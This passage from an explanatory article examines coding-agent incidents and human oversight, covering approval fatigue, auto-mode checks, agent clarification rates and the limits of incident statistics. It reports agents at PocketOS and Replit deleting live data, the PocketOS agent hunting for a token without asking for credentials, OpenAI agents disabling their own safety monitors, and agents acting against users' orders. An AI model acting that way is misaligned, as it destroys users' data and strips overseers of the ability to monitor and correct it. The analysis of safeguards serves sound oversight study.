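The errors did so much damage because the agents had too much access. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the PocketOS agent from deleting the live volume, and a separate test database would have kept the Replit agent from deleting live records. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that its set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate test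 and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent usually reads live data through a copy it can't change.

Access doesn't explain why either agent chose to delete anything, but it was the easiest cause to remove, since a restricted token limits what an agent can do even when it misunderstands the task. Even a developer may not know why its agents overstepped. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety-monitoring systems during coding jobs. The company hadn't determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

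### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

Many coding agents ask the user to approve each risky command, which should catch a misreading before it does harm. But Claude Code users approve nearly all of these requests. Anthropic earlier reported a rate of 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how attentive people are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

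Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and that a user rejects 3% of all requests and 13.6% of the dangerous ones. The user then rejects 30 requests, of which only one or two are dangerous, and approves the other eight or nine dangerous ones. Confirmation offers little protection in this case, even though the user has to answer all 1,000 requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command did damage, so people guarding their own data may be more careful. Anthropic was also comparing requests for approval with its own product, auto mode, in which another model checks each action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Willison, a software developer, accepts that this is better than constant requests for approval but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through.

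Auto mode has the same problem inferring intent. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user may have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

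People look more carefully at plans than at individual commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of commands. They probably reject some plans because they prefer another approach, not because the agent made a mistake. Still, a plan shows how the agent has understood the task, which a command may not. The PocketOS command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so someone could have read it carefully and approved it without realising that it referred to the live database. Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as having a person type the volume's name. This would help most if the name made clear that the volume held live data.

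### How often agents stop to ask

Users can also let an agent work and step in when it goes wrong. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. The experienced users also approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, while newer users did so in about 20%. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from checking every step to watching for trouble. Experienced users may also be giving the agent harder tasks, on which users interrupt more often.

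The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The table lists its most common reasons for stopping.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather test results or other diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
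| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The PocketOS agent had a problem with credentials and could have stopped for the fourth of these reasons. It searched for a token instead.

The 13% is not the share of vague requests that the agent asked about. To calculate that share, researchers would have to find the vague requests on which it proceeded without asking, and many of those would look like ordinary successful work. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that it sometimes asks too little. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrected something, and a question might have elicited some of that information earlier.

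Cursor reports that its system interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode, in which a model checks the agent's actions. This figure isn't comparable to the 9% for experienced Claude Code users, because Cursor counts chats in which the system interrupts the person, while Anthropic counts turns in which the person interrupts the agent. If turns were independent, a 9% chance of interruption in each turn would give a 61% chance of at least one interruption in a ten-turn session.

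### Why incident reports give no failure rate

To get a failure rate from incident reports, we would need two further numbers:

Failure rate = reported failures ÷ (share of failures reported × number of runs)

If people report one in a hundred deletions and agents have done a million comparable tasks, ten publicly known deletions imply a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The rate falls to 1 in 500,000 if people report half of all deletions and agents have done ten million such tasks. UnderSpecBench could report a rate because it set the number of runs and scored them all.

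The AI Incident Database, which based its PocketOS entry on three reports, leaves out uneventful runs. A dramatic loss is also much more likely to attract attention than a wrong branch that someone quietly restores. Even the details of well-known cases can be unreliable. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task and lists significant data loss, but the cause is open to dispute, and Railway recovered the data.

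Trends in reports of misbehaviour are hard to interpret without knowing how much agent use has grown. TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions* describes a study that found nearly 700 cases of agents acting against users' orders, with a fivefold rise in reports between October 2025 and March 2026. But the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. If overall agent use grew fivefold over the study's six months, the rate of misbehaviour may not have changed.

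Companies also have records of uneventful sessions, but their published figures don't yet show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Anthropic studied only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among these, it found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the system flags one session in 1,000, the 6.3% rate is equivalent to 63 per million sessions overall. If it flags one in 100, the figure is 630 per million. Neither figure includes harm that the system failed to flag.
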